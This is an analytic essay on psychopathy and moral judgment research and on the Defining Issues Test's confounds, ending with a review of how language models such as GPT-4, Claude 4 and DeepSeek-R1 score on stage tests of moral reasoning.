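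An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. Some parts of the score predicted it, and so did things unrelated to psychopathy, such as IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that the evidence was not enough to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

With 109 offenders, a correlation weaker than about .2 could easily go unnoticed, so a small deficit remains possible. The links with parts of the psychopathy score also make one possible, since a total score can hide opposite effects, as *Rational, emotional, or both* found with sacrificial dilemmas. But Blair's result suggested a much larger deficit, and none that large appeared once the incentive to over-condemn was removed.

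The forced-choice version is a good test of whether someone knows which acts other people consider wrong in themselves, but a poor test of whether they know why. An offender who had learned only that hitting belongs in one group and talking in class in the other would score as well as one who was thinking about the child who gets hit. This also matters for language models, because researchers have since given GPT-4 scenarios from this study.

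#### Younger offenders

*Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010) compares 115 male adolescents, of whom 45 had high psychopathy scores, 31 medium and 39 low. When the usual rules applied, the three groups did not differ in how well they distinguished moral from conventional wrongs. However, the high scorers tended to see both kinds of act as more permissible than the low scorers did, and they thought the conventional wrongs were less serious.

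A boy can therefore sort acts correctly and still object to all of them less than other boys do. A test that measures only the sorting would not detect his weaker objections.

The adolescents were also lenient where Blair's adults had been strict. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser point out that a lack of emotion does not obviously explain why the bias reverses with age. They add that both age groups judged scenarios written for children, so nobody knows how psychopathic adults would do on an adult version.

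An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) offers two possible reasons why juvenile offenders show a broader range of unusual moral judgments than adults with psychopathic traits. Moral reasoning may mature with age, or adults may get better at presenting themselves in a socially desirable way. Self-presentation would also explain why the adults in Blair's study judged strictly, but it can't explain the results of Aharoni and colleagues, because strict answers did not help participants on their task.

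### Sacrificing one person to save several

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) used dilemmas with no agreed answer. In the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a person can save them by flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one other person. In another, the only way to save them is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man.

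Cima and colleagues gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a forensic psychiatric hospital in the Netherlands, and to 35 men with no convictions. The men answered yes or no. All three groups were more willing to accept impersonal harms, like flipping the switch, than personal ones, like pushing the man. The psychopathic offenders' answers did not differ significantly from the other groups' on either kind of harm. In several dilemmas, nearly all the men, including the psychopathic offenders, gave the same answer.

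The psychopathic group's emotions did seem unusual. In a laboratory stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in both other groups but not significantly in the psychopathic group. Cima and colleagues argue that people do not need normal emotions to judge these dilemmas normally. They also cite brain-imaging work by Andrea Glenn and colleagues, in which psychopathic people outside prison judged the same dilemmas normally. These people showed less activity than others in the amygdala, which helps to process fear, and more in a frontal area used for deliberate reasoning, so they may have reached the usual answers in a different way.

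#### What 14 men can show

A comparison between 14 men and 35 men has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, around 0.9 standard deviations or more. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that psychopaths' judgments of these dilemmas are extremely abnormal, but it could have missed a moderate difference.

There are hints of a difference between the groups. In 11 of the personal dilemmas, the harm would benefit other people, and on 8 of these the psychopathic men said yes more often than the other groups. In four cases the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. With groups of this size, the margin of error for a single yes-or-no question is about 30 points in either direction, so these gaps could be real or due to chance. Researchers could tell which with five times as many psychopathic offenders.

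Cima and colleagues also report PCL-R figures that can't all be right. They counted a man as psychopathic if he scored at least 26, and the psychopathic group's reported mean was 27.1, with a standard deviation of 8.6. If every man in that group scored 26 or more and the mean was 27.1, the standard deviation could not be above about 4. Either one of the numbers is a mistake or some of the "psychopathic" men scored well below the cut-off, which would make it harder to find a difference between the groups.

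#### A stage test in the same study

Cima and colleagues also gave all three groups the Sociomoral Reflection Measure, one of the stage tests in the meta-analysis. They wanted to check whether the psychopathic men were lying about the dilemmas, so they asked directly about familiar matters such as keeping promises and not stealing. The psychopathic men averaged 276, the men with no convictions 286 and the other offenders 290, and none of the differences was significant.

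This is a rare comparison between psychopathic adults and non-offenders. The 10-point gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, much smaller than the studies of delinquent boys might suggest. But with so few men, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0.9 standard deviations against the psychopathic men to about 0.4 in their favour. The offenders also had less education than the men with no convictions.

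It isn't clear that the test can detect lying, because a man who wants to impress his assessors will say that keeping promises is very important, just as a man who believes it would.

### Accidents

The clearest difference between offenders comes from a study of accidental harm. Young and colleagues tested 20 inmates with PCL-R scores of 30 or more and 25 with scores of 20 or less, all white men from a Wisconsin prison. The groups had almost the same average IQ (102) and age (32), so the study avoids a problem found in much of the work on stage tests.

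Each man read 48 short stories. In one, Grace is touring a chemical plant and makes coffee for a friend, who asks for sugar. Grace finds white powder in a container labelled "sugar" and puts some in the cup. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. In another version, the label says "toxic" and Grace puts the powder in anyway, but it turns out to be sugar and the friend is fine. Young and colleagues could separate judgments about intentions from judgments about outcomes by changing what Grace believes and what happens to her friend.

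The men rated each act from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible). These were the averages:

| What the person in the story did | Psychopathic inmates | Non-psychopathic inmates |
|---|---|---|
| Meant harm and caused it | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Meant harm but caused none | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Caused harm by accident | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| Neither meant nor caused harm | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The groups gave almost identical ratings except on accidents, which the psychopathic men judged more leniently. Young and colleagues think the other inmates reacted emotionally to the friend's death even though Grace hadn't meant to cause it, and that the psychopathic men reacted less. When harm is deliberate, anyone who understands the intention can give the normal answer without feeling anything for the victim. That would explain why earlier studies, which asked only about deliberate acts, tended to find no difference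 between the groups.

Young and colleagues also consider an explanation based on attention. Psychopathic offenders tend to ignore information that conflicts with what they are already focused on, so they may have focused on Grace's innocent belief and given little thought to the death. Other people often let a bad outcome make them doubt how innocent the person was. The study was not designed to decide between these explanations.

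The psychopathic men were probably not being lenient to look good, since a man trying to seem reformed would be more likely to judge someone who had killed a friend harshly. Their judgment was also not obviously wrong. Grace had no way of knowing about the poison, and many philosophers would say that she did nothing impermissible. Young children judge accidents more harshly than adults, partly because they are still learning to take account of what other people believe. By that standard, the psychopathic men look more mature than the other inmates, although they may have reached their judgments by caring less about the victim.

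The finding needs replication. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations and only just reaches statistical significance. Another 19 inmates with intermediate PCL-R scores rated accidents much as the non-psychopathic men did. Across all 64 men, the correlation between psychopathy and leniency was .22, which is not significant. But the effect was spread across stories and men. The psychopathic group was more lenient on 37 of the 48 stories, and 15 of its 20 members were more lenient than the average non-psychopathic inmate.

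### People outside prison

Other researchers have looked for similar differences in students and members of the public who vary in psychopathic traits. These people can answer anonymously and have no parole decision at stake. But few of them would score near the cut-off for psychopathy, so their answers can do little more than suggest what to look for in offenders.

#### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

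In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave ten sacrificial dilemmas to 102 French university students, 91 of them women. In one, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep. For each dilemma, the students answered whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it.

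Students with more psychopathic traits were no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable, but they were more likely to say they would carry it out. The link came from traits such as callousness and manipulation. A student who scored 10 points higher on these traits, a large difference in this group, had about 50% higher odds of saying they would do it.

These results are too weak to show that psychopathic traits change what people are willing to do without affecting their moral knowledge. The effect on choice was significant and the effect on judgment was not, but the difference between the two effects is small relative to their uncertainty and could easily be chance. People who answer "Would you?" are also only predicting what they would do in an imaginary emergency, which is very different from acting in a real one.

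Tassy and colleagues suggest that question wording could explain why studies of psychopaths disagree. In their account, Cima and colleagues found normal answers because they asked whether the act was moral, while studies that asked "Would you?" found abnormal ones. But the Cima study's methods section gives its question as "Would you X?" If that is right, psychopathic offenders gave normal answers to the question that is supposed to bring out abnormal ones, so wording may still matter but doesn't explain this disagreement.

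#### Frightening someone

Hurting people and frightening them usually go together, so a study that asks only about physical harm can't show whether a psychopathic person fails to take into account the harm or the fear. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015), Cardinale and Marsh tried to separate the two. They quote a psychopathic sex offender who, when asked why he felt no empathy for his victims, said that they were frightened but that he didn't really understand it. He added, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

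In their first study, 40 people from in and around Georgetown University judged whether it was acceptable to say things to another person such as "You better watch your back." People with more psychopathic traits thought it more acceptable to say frightening things, with a correlation of .35. Psychopathic traits were not significantly related to how much weight people gave to physical harm on a separate questionnaire.

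The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because people who were more psychopathic also gave slightly less weight to harm (a correlation of −.13). Both links are in the same direction, and a sample of 40 is too small to show that one is stronger than the other. The two measures were also very different, since one covered particular remarks and the other covered general attitudes.

Cardinale and Marsh recognised that second problem and later wrote new dilemmas. Each of eight stories had four versions, in which the victim suffered physical harm, fear, both or neither, while everything else stayed the same. Across three studies, they found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about causing fear but had little effect on those about causing physical harm. Researchers could test this in prisons, where people with severe psychopathy are easier to find. The result on accidents fits this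 finding loosely, since in both cases psychopathic people seem to give less weight to what the victim goes through. But the accident stories involved injury and death, and the victims often had no time to be afraid.

#### One's own view and society's

Someone who calls a cruel act acceptable may not know that other people condemn it, or may know this and disagree with them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that tried to distinguish these explanations. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found the acts in a set of dilemmas acceptable, and asked others whether society would. Psychopathic traits should be related to both sets of answers if they go with ignorance of society's standards, but mainly to people's own views if they go with different personal standards. The results suggested that both ignorance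 and different personal standards play a part.

This simple design would be useful with offenders, because most of the tasks in this section leave it unclear whether an offender is reporting his own opinion or the one he thinks he ought to have.

### Which moral knowledge looks intact

Psychopathic offenders seem to know which ordinary acts are wrong. They can pick out acts that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, on tests where guessing or condemning every act doesn't help. They condemn deliberate harm as strongly as other inmates do. They also condemn a failed attempt to poison someone, even though nobody gets hurt, which shows they understand that intentions matter. These judgments don't take eloquence, and it is hard to see how offenders could make them if they had learned only to sound moral.

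It is less clear whether psychopathic offenders grasp how much a victim's suffering should count. Psychopathic inmates judged accidental deaths more leniently, and people outside prison with psychopathic traits were more accepting of causing fear. These judgments may not reflect missing knowledge, since a person can know that a threat frightens people and still give that fear less weight.

Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and therefore do not make moral judgments in the ordinary sense. He and his collaborators gave inmates a rapid test in which a word such as "murder" appears just before something else they must respond to. The response takes less than a second and is hard to fake. Among inmates low in psychopathy, words for moral wrongs automatically triggered a negative response. This effect was much weaker or absent among those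 high in psychopathy, although other unpleasant words had the normal effect on them.

This is compatible with the 2012 study he worked on, because an inmate could correctly sort moral from conventional wrongs without reacting to any of them. But a fast negative reaction is not the same as understanding. A judge who has tried a hundred murder cases might react less to the word "murder" than most people do and still understand better why murder is wrong.

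Knowledge of reasons is what these tasks test least. They record whether an offender says that hitting is wrong, but rarely require him to explain why in a case he has not met before. The women in the 1951 study went wrong when they had to supply their own answers.

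## Verbal ability, politics and faking as causes of high human scores

An offender's score is hard to interpret without knowing what raises scores in general. Researchers have studied this mostly with the DIT and in students. Since the 1980s they have debated whether a high P score reflects mature moral judgment or could equally result from left-wing politics or a good vocabulary.

### Answering as a radical

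In 1983, Emler, Renwick and Malone had left-wing, moderate and right-wing students take the DIT twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a conservative or a radical would. The right-wing and moderate students earned higher P scores when they answered as they thought a radical would.

A test of development has a problem if people can raise their scores on request. Pretending to be a professor doesn't raise anyone's score on a vocabulary test, because it doesn't teach them new words. But suppose a right-wing student scores 30 when he answers as himself and 45 when he answers as a radical. He presumably understood the post-conventional items the first time and ranked them lower because he disagreed with them. His 30 would then reflect his opinions more than how far his understanding had developed. Emler and colleagues drew that conclusion in a passage that Rest and colleagues quote,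 calling moral reasoning and political attitude "by and large one and the same thing".

A defender of the DIT can reply that the student may know only that radicals talk about rights and unjust laws, and pick items that mention them without understanding them. His score of 45 would then reflect a political stance he can imitate, and his ordinary score of 30 could still reflect what he understands. But the defender must then concede that someone can earn a high P score just by knowing what a certain sort of person would say.

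The DIT has some protection against crude imitation. Some of its items express hostility to the established order without offering any principle to replace it, and these earn no P points. An item in the Singh story about whether private property exists so that the rich can exploit the poor seems to be one of them, and a student with a simplistic idea of radicals might well rank it first. Emler's students still raised their P scores, so they can't have been relying on hostility alone.

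Later experiments mostly supported Emler. In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) ran a similar test with 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture, and interpreted the results as supporting Emler. Accounting researchers then took up the question because accountants had been scoring low on the DIT and politics might explain why. Fisher and Sweeney had accounting undergraduates answer once for themselves and once as an extreme liberal or an extreme conservative. They concluded that ideology can affect the score without any change in moral maturity.

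When the same person takes the test twice, the second set of instructions makes it obvious that the answers should change, and people may exaggerate the change to comply. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002) reports an experiment that compared different groups instead and also found a political bias.

But at least one other experiment failed to replicate this result. Students who were not liberals did not gain points by answering as liberals, and students who were not conservatives did not lose points by answering as conservatives. Bernardi, Bean and Massey also had doubts about the seven-point scale that Fisher and Sweeney used to sort students into liberals, moderates and conservatives. Many people can probably raise their P scores by answering as radicals, but it is still unclear how much they gain and how reliably.

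### Is the DIT a political questionnaire?

Emler returned to the argument in 1998 with two new co-authors, Palmer-Canton and St. James. The test's developers answered in *What does the DIT measure?* (Thoma, Barnett and colleagues, 1999).

The DIT's developers acknowledge that its scores correlate with political attitudes. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) review several dozen such correlations and report values of .40 to .65. They think this is to be expected, because someone who moves from the maintaining-norms schema to the post-conventional one stops supporting authorities without question and starts holding them to account, and so usually finds liberal politics more congenial. They add that two things can be correlated and still be distinct, as height and weight are.

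In the study that introduced the DIT-2, Rest and colleagues tested whether the DIT measures only liberalism. Participants filled in a questionnaire about civil liberties, with statements such as that books should be banned if their authors had taken part in "un-American activities". N2 scores correlated at .50 with support for civil liberties. If the DIT measured only liberalism, controlling for people's politics should have pushed the correlation towards zero, but it was .51 after controlling for conservatism and religious fundamentalism.

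I don't think Emler would need to give up on hearing this.

The study measured conservatism only roughly, with a single five-point question. Opinions about banning books are themselves political, so the results would look much the same if the DIT were simply a better measure of political outlook than that question. A more convincing test would use the DIT to predict something nonpolitical.

Moral reasoning scores are much less closely related to the political label people choose for themselves than to their views on rights. In the DIT-2 study, no correlation among moral judgment, conservatism and fundamentalism was stronger than .28. A later meta-analysis of 14 studies, with 12,814 people, found an association of only −0.07 between moral reasoning and political orientation.

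The definition of post-conventional thinking is also partly political. Rest and colleagues exclude any ethical theory that bases moral duties on God's will and puts them beyond scrutiny. A religious conservative who has thought hard about morality and reached that view will tend to score low, and more thinking won't raise the score unless it changes the view.

### Trying to look good

Few people taking a moral test have a reason to imitate a radical. A prisoner hoping for parole would instead try to look like a good man, which doesn't seem to raise scores. In 1975, McGeorge asked students to fake their answers on the DIT. Those who tried to look bad lowered their P scores, but those who tried to look good did not raise theirs.

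This fits Emler's result if most people don't know which items earn points. Many people think a good person respects the law, so they may try to look good by ranking Stage 4 items highly. When they answer as a radical would, they happen to favour the items that earn points.

Similar evidence comes from prisoners. Kantner (1984), in *Moral Judgment, Criminal Behavior and Personality in Adult Offenders*, gave the DIT to men entering two maximum-security prisons in the American Midwest. Their average P score was the lowest reported for any group at the time. Among the 159 men in the analysis, P scores had almost no correlation (−.07) with scores on a scale of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

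Test-takers can still fake a high score on the DIT, because Rest's group has published the scoring rules and anyone who has read them can choose the items that raise the score.

### The case for verbal ability

Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) posed the most serious challenge to the DIT based on verbal ability, in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* In two studies, they gave the DIT to adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability, who outscored both their average-ability peers and college freshmen four to five years older.

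The freshmen had more schooling and life experience, which are supposed to drive moral development. Sanders and colleagues compared several possible explanations and concluded that the gifted adolescents' advantage came from their verbal ability. They could not confirm that the DIT measures anything distinct from verbal ability, and they advised researchers to measure it in any study of moral reasoning.

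Sanders's data fit two explanations of this result. Verbal ability may help people with the test, since a strong reader can make sense of a cryptic item that a weaker reader skips. Or it may help them develop moral judgment, since a child who reads widely and follows arguments easily will meet ideas about rights and fairness sooner. In the second case the high scores are valid, and controlling for verbal ability removes some of what the DIT is meant to measure.

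Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry replied in 1999 with a review of more than 20 studies. According to Rest and colleagues, the review shows that DIT scores carry information beyond verbal ability and general intelligence. The scores still helped predict what a measure of moral judgment should predict, including gains over time, the effects of moral education and helpful behaviour.

This answers the claim that the DIT is nothing but a verbal test. It doesn't show how much of a typical score is verbal, and "beyond verbal ability" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because researchers often measure verbal ability with a short and imperfect test. Suppose that verbal ability fully explained why DIT scores go with some kind of good behaviour, with a correlation of .6 with the DIT and .5 with the behaviour. The DIT and the behaviour would then have a correlation of .6 × .5 = .30, and perfect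 control for verbal ability would bring it to zero. But a vocabulary test with a reliability of .7 (meaning that 30% of the variation in its scores is random error) would show correlations of only about .50 and .42. The partial correlation would be:

(.30 − .50 × .42) ÷ √[(1 − .50²) × (1 − .42²)] ≈ .11

A link of .11 would remain, and a large enough sample would make it statistically significant, although in this example the DIT adds nothing.

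Studies that control for ability have had mixed results. Adjusting for IQ removed the link between psychopathy and low DIT scores among the secure-hospital patients described earlier, but adjusting for vocabulary barely changed it among American undergraduates.

Verbal ability alone does not easily explain Kantner's results with prisoners, whom he grouped by the kind of reason they favoured. The 21 men who favoured principled reasons and the 16 who favoured Stage 2 reasons both had an average IQ of 98. The groups differed significantly only in education: the men who favoured principled reasons averaged 12.1 years of schooling, and the other groups averaged 10.3 to 11.2. These men also had the highest average reading score, but the difference was not significant in groups this small. Kantner still thought the DIT depended on verbal skill, and he recommended a three-story version for prisoners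 who might get bored or lose concentration.

The meta-analysis mentioned above covered 18 studies with 6,992 people and found an effect of 0.24 between moral reasoning and academic ability. If that effect is treated as a correlation, academic ability accounts for about 6% of the variation in moral reasoning scores. Other evidence suggests a larger role for understanding. DIT scores correlate in the .60s with tests of how well people comprehend moral ideas, and it seems hard to do well on those tests without being good with words.

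*Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 completed tests, found that the order of the stages in people's answers matched the theory well. This supports the developers, since a random collection of political slogans would be unlikely to produce that order. But the higher-stage items are also more abstract, so a scale of reading difficulty might produce much the same order.

### Items that mean nothing

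Rest's group knew that some people might choose items because they sounded lofty, so it included five items in the test to catch them. The one in the Singh story uses philosophical vocabulary but means nothing: "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?"

Meaningless items earn ranking points like any others. On the original DIT, a total of 8 or more points on these items disqualifies the whole test. The DIT-2 allows up to 10. A person who ranks a meaningless item first in two stories gets 4 + 4 = 8 points, which disqualifies their test on the original DIT but not on the DIT-2. If they also rank one second in a third story, they get 3 more points, and the total of 11 disqualifies their test on both versions.

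Few people seem to fail the check for meaningless items, although Rest and colleagues do not give a separate figure for it. In their sample of 200, the original rules excluded 46 people (23%) and the new rules excluded 8 (4%). Both sets of rules combine this check with three others, for missing answers, for giving nearly every item the same rating, and for rankings that contradict the ratings. At most 4% of the sample can therefore have failed the meaningless-item check under the new rules. Over 25 years, contradictions between rankings and ratings accounted for most of the discarded tests.

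Kantner discarded the tests of 39 of 210 prisoners (19%) because their answers were incomplete or inconsistent, a rate no higher than that for the mixed sample of students under the original rules. But about 90 of the 300 men he approached never completed the test, some because they couldn't read.

The nonsense-item check detects test-takers who are impressed by long words they don't understand, but not those who understand the items and rank the principled ones first because educated people approve of them. Strong verbal skills make the nonsense easier to spot, so the most articulate test-takers are the least likely to fail.

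### Picking a reason and producing one

People look more advanced on the DIT than in Kohlberg's interview, partly because the interview misses ideas they can't put into words. Rest and colleagues compare this to remembering a telephone number from ten years ago, which most people would struggle to recall but could probably pick out of a list of five.

The scoring method also contributes to high DIT scores. An interviewee who never mentions a principle gets no credit for principled reasoning, whereas a person who ranks DIT items at random gets a P score of about 29. A P score of 35 is therefore compatible with very little post-conventional thinking, and does not mean that a third of someone's moral reasoning is principled.

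The gap should be small for articulate people, who can compose a principled argument about as easily as they can recognise one. High scores on both kinds of test could therefore still be due to their verbal ability.

### Schooling and ethics classes

College has a large effect. In a dozen studies that followed 755 students from their first year to their last, DIT scores rose by 0.80 standard deviations, or about 10 points if the standard deviation is 13. Rest and colleagues describe this as one of the most dramatic gains of any characteristic measured in college students. The gain can't be due only to brighter students staying in education, because these studies followed the same people. But a ten-year study found that people who didn't go to college improved too, so some of the rise probably comes from age and experience.

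Ethics classes have a smaller effect. Scores rise by about 5 points after courses in discussing dilemmas, compared with about 1 point in comparison groups. Retaking the test evidently does little by itself, so the classes do teach something. They may teach students to see moral problems more clearly, or just what a good answer to a dilemma sounds like, and the DIT would show the same gain either way.

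### How much of a score these causes explain

Level of education explains the most variation in scores. In the DIT-2 study, it correlated .69 with the N2 score, accounting for 48% of the variation. Random error accounts for about another 19%, based on the test's reliability of .81. The remaining third or so reflects everything unrelated to schooling, including politics, verbal ability not gained at school, and any values people hold regardless of education. The sample ranged from ninth graders to doctoral students, so education would explain less among people with similar schooling.

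Part of the 48% may reflect people becoming wiser or more principled through education, rather than more articulate. The score cannot separate these effects, and the experiments on faking show that people can sometimes raise their scores without changing their views.

These findings predict that a test-taker with great verbal skill and wide reading would score around the level of graduate students. The test-taker would also ignore the meaningless items, do well whether choosing reasons or composing them, and be able to shift the score by playing a political role. These predictions hold whether or not the test-taker cares about the principles.

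A high score from such a test-taker is therefore weak evidence of good values. Suppose that 90% of very articulate people with good values would score above 50, and 80% of equally articulate people without good values would too. If the odds of good values were even before the test, a score above 50 would raise them only to 9 to 8. A score below 50 would lower them to 1 to 2, because someone who can easily recognise a principled reason has probably ranked it low on purpose.

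## Stage tests given to language models

Language models are trained on far more text than any student has read, and they write fluently. The findings on people therefore suggest that they should score about as high as graduate students on a stage test, and most recent models do. An exception is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which scored close to chance on the DIT in 2025, although it reaches Stages 5 and 6 when it writes its own answers to dilemmas.

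### The first DIT scores

Tanmay and colleagues tested seven models in 2023. The oldest was GPT-3, from 2020, and the strongest was GPT-4. They took five stories from the original DIT and wrote four of their own. In one of the new stories, a software engineer has promised to officiate at his best friend's wedding but discovers a bug that threatens customers' privacy and that only he can fix. They left out the DIT's story about a doctor who might give a suffering patient an overdose, because most of the models would not respond to it.

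A model may favour an item just because of its place in the list. To guard against this, Tanmay and colleagues used 8 different orders of the 12 items and all 6 orders of the three possible verdicts (yes, no and can't decide), which makes 48 versions of each story. One model, Google's PaLM-2, gave no answer to one of the stories, so these averages cover the other eight:

| Model | P score |
|---|---|
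| GPT-4 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 56.4 |
| Llama2-Chat | 52.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 52.2 |
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | 31.2 |
| Random ranking | 31.3 |

Across all nine stories, GPT-4 scored 55.7, within the usual range for graduate students. GPT-3 scored 29.8, slightly below the 30.6 expected from random ranking.

GPT-3 couldn't follow the full instructions, so Tanmay and colleagues shortened them until it gave usable answers. Even then, it often chose the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever they were about. Its score doesn't support Tanmay and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3 is incapable of moral reasoning, because a person who couldn't read the form would get the same score. The later models had been through post-training, which, among other things, teaches a model to follow instructions. Better instruction-following alone could explain much of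 the rise from 31 to 49.

The averages also hide large differences between stories. A follow-up, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), lists GPT-4's scores story by story. GPT-4 scored 87 on a story about a school principal who might stop a controversial student newspaper, but only 31 on one about whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life. Random ranking would score 25 on either story.

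Another low score came from a story in which a man called Webster must decide whether to hire a worker from a minority in a prejudiced community. All the models agreed that Webster should, but Khandelwal and colleagues found that they mostly ranked personal-interest items at the top, and GPT-4 scored only 40. The models chose low-stage reasons for a verdict that most readers would approve of. People who suspect that models only sound good would have expected high-minded reasons whatever the verdict.

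### The same stories in other languages

Khandelwal and colleagues translated the nine stories with Google Translate, had native speakers check the results, and gave them to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat. GPT-4 had these average P scores:

| Language | GPT-4's P score |
|---|---|
| English | 55.7 |
| Spanish | 54.1 |
| Russian | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 49.4 |
| Swahili | 47.4 |
| Hindi | 42.4 |

ChatGPT scored 48.1 in English but 25.6 in Hindi, which is below the score expected from random ranking. Llama2-Chat scored 48.9 in English but 30.3 in Swahili.

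The models generally scored lowest in the languages that probably made up the least of their training data. We would expect this if the score depends heavily on verbal skill, as Sanders and colleagues argued about gifted adolescents. A reader who knows little Hindi may not recognize the line of thought that a vague DIT item is meant to suggest.

Poor comprehension doesn't explain everything. On the Heinz story, GPT-4 scored 64 in English, 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi. But it scored 80 in Chinese on the newspaper story, so it evidently had no general trouble with the language. Perhaps Chinese writing about a husband's duty to his wife uses different arguments from English writing, or the translation changed the meaning of a few important items.

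People's judgments can also change with language. Khandelwal and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. But it would be odd to say someone holds the principle that life outranks property if he ranks it near the top in English and hardly uses it in Chinese.

### Chatbots from 2025

Han and Chua used the DIT-2 in the last week of August 2025, when Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 5 were new. They report these means over ten runs:

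| Chatbot | P score | N2 score | Personal-interest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 20.6 |
| Claude 4.1 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 22.4 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 59.4 | 57.9 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 14.8 |

Han and Chua write that ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher on personal interest than either Claude model. Their table and statistical comparisons both show it scoring lower, so the text is presumably a slip.

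All four chatbots had N2 scores above 53.3, the average for graduate and professional students in the study that introduced the DIT-2. Their P scores were also far above 35.1, the mean for people who took the test between 2005 and 2009. Under the scoring rules, every run of every chatbot counted as showing a clear preference for post-conventional reasons.

#### Ten runs are not ten people

Ten runs of Claude 4 use the same model weights and differ only because the software picks words partly at random. They are therefore more like one student who takes the test ten times, forgetting it each time, than like ten students with different upbringings.

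The spread of the scores is correspondingly small. The standard deviation of the P score across runs was between 1.1 and 2.9 points. It is usually 10 to 14 points among people with the same level of education, and it can be larger. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) gives a standard deviation of 21.7 for undergraduates on a simplified version of the DIT. (ChatGPT scored 45.8 on that version, a little below the undergraduates' median of 50.)

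Han and Chua found that many of the differences between chatbots were statistically significant, including Claude 4's 5.4-point lead over Claude 4.1. This means the lead would probably reappear if they ran the same five stories again with the same wording. But it is only weak evidence about whether Claude 4 would still be ahead on five other stories, and running the same five more times wouldn't make it stronger.

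GPT-4's scores by story show roughly how much the choice of stories matters. Its averages on the nine stories have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so its average on five stories picked at random would have a standard error of nearly 8 points (17 ÷ √5). Han and Chua's four chatbots scored within 6.2 points of one another. They took the same stories, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but 6.2 points is only about three of the 50 ranking points on the DIT-2. A chatbot could lose that many by ranking one item differently in one story. Han and Chua suggest that frequent alignment adjustments may have constrained Claude 4.1, but the difference is too small to need such an explanation.

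The published figures also don't quite fit ten runs. A P score on the DIT-2 should always be an even number, because each ranking point is worth 2. No ten even numbers have a mean of 57.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14, though five whole numbers could. Han and Chua may have calculated the table from fewer values than they describe, or scored the test in an unusual way. Either way, the discrepancy is unlikely to change the overall result, because the averages are so far above ordinary human scores.

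#### A reasoning model near chance

DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave the model the DIT, using the same prompt structure as Khandelwal and colleagues. It scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, while GPT-4 had scored 55.7 and 49.4.

Marjanović and colleagues interpret these scores as moral reasoning somewhere between self-preservation and social convention. But random ranking on the DIT gives a score of about 29, so R1 may have done the ranking badly, as GPT-3 did. Its written reasoning suggests that poor ranking is not the whole explanation, since it consistently put responsibility to society and professional duty ahead of kindness and autonomy. A model that gives priority to professional duty would tend to rank Stage 4 items highly and so get a low P score. We would need to see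 which items R1 ranked first to decide between these explanations, but Marjanović and colleagues could not publish its answers because the DIT is under copyright.

R1's results are a reason not to assume that scores rise as models get better at reasoning. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a stage test of a model released in 2026.

### Could the models have beaten the test?

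#### Item order

GPT-3's pattern of choosing positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 was easy to detect because Tanmay and colleagues kept changing the order of the items. With one fixed order, GPT-3 would have given much the same ranking every time and looked very consistent, but its score would have depended on which items were in those positions. For example, if the items in positions 1 and 3 were post-conventional and the model ranked them first and second, it would earn 4 + 3 = 7 points out of 10, a P score of 70 for the story.

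Han and Chua don't report changing the order. The chatbots they tested are much more capable than GPT-3 and probably didn't choose by position alone, but a mild preference for certain positions would affect all ten runs the same way. The ten runs were meant to measure inconsistency, so this preference would not show up in the results.

#### Meaningless items

None of these studies reports whether a model passed the DIT's check for meaningless items. Tanmay and colleagues describe the items but give no results for them.

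In Han and Chua's data, the average scores for personal interest, maintaining norms and post-conventional reasoning add up to exactly 100 for each of the four chatbots. Claude 4, for example, scored 20.6, 16.4 and 63.0. Unless Han and Chua rescaled the scores, this leaves no points for meaningless items or for items that express only hostility to the established order. The chatbots seem to have avoided the meaningless items completely, as a very articulate person would.

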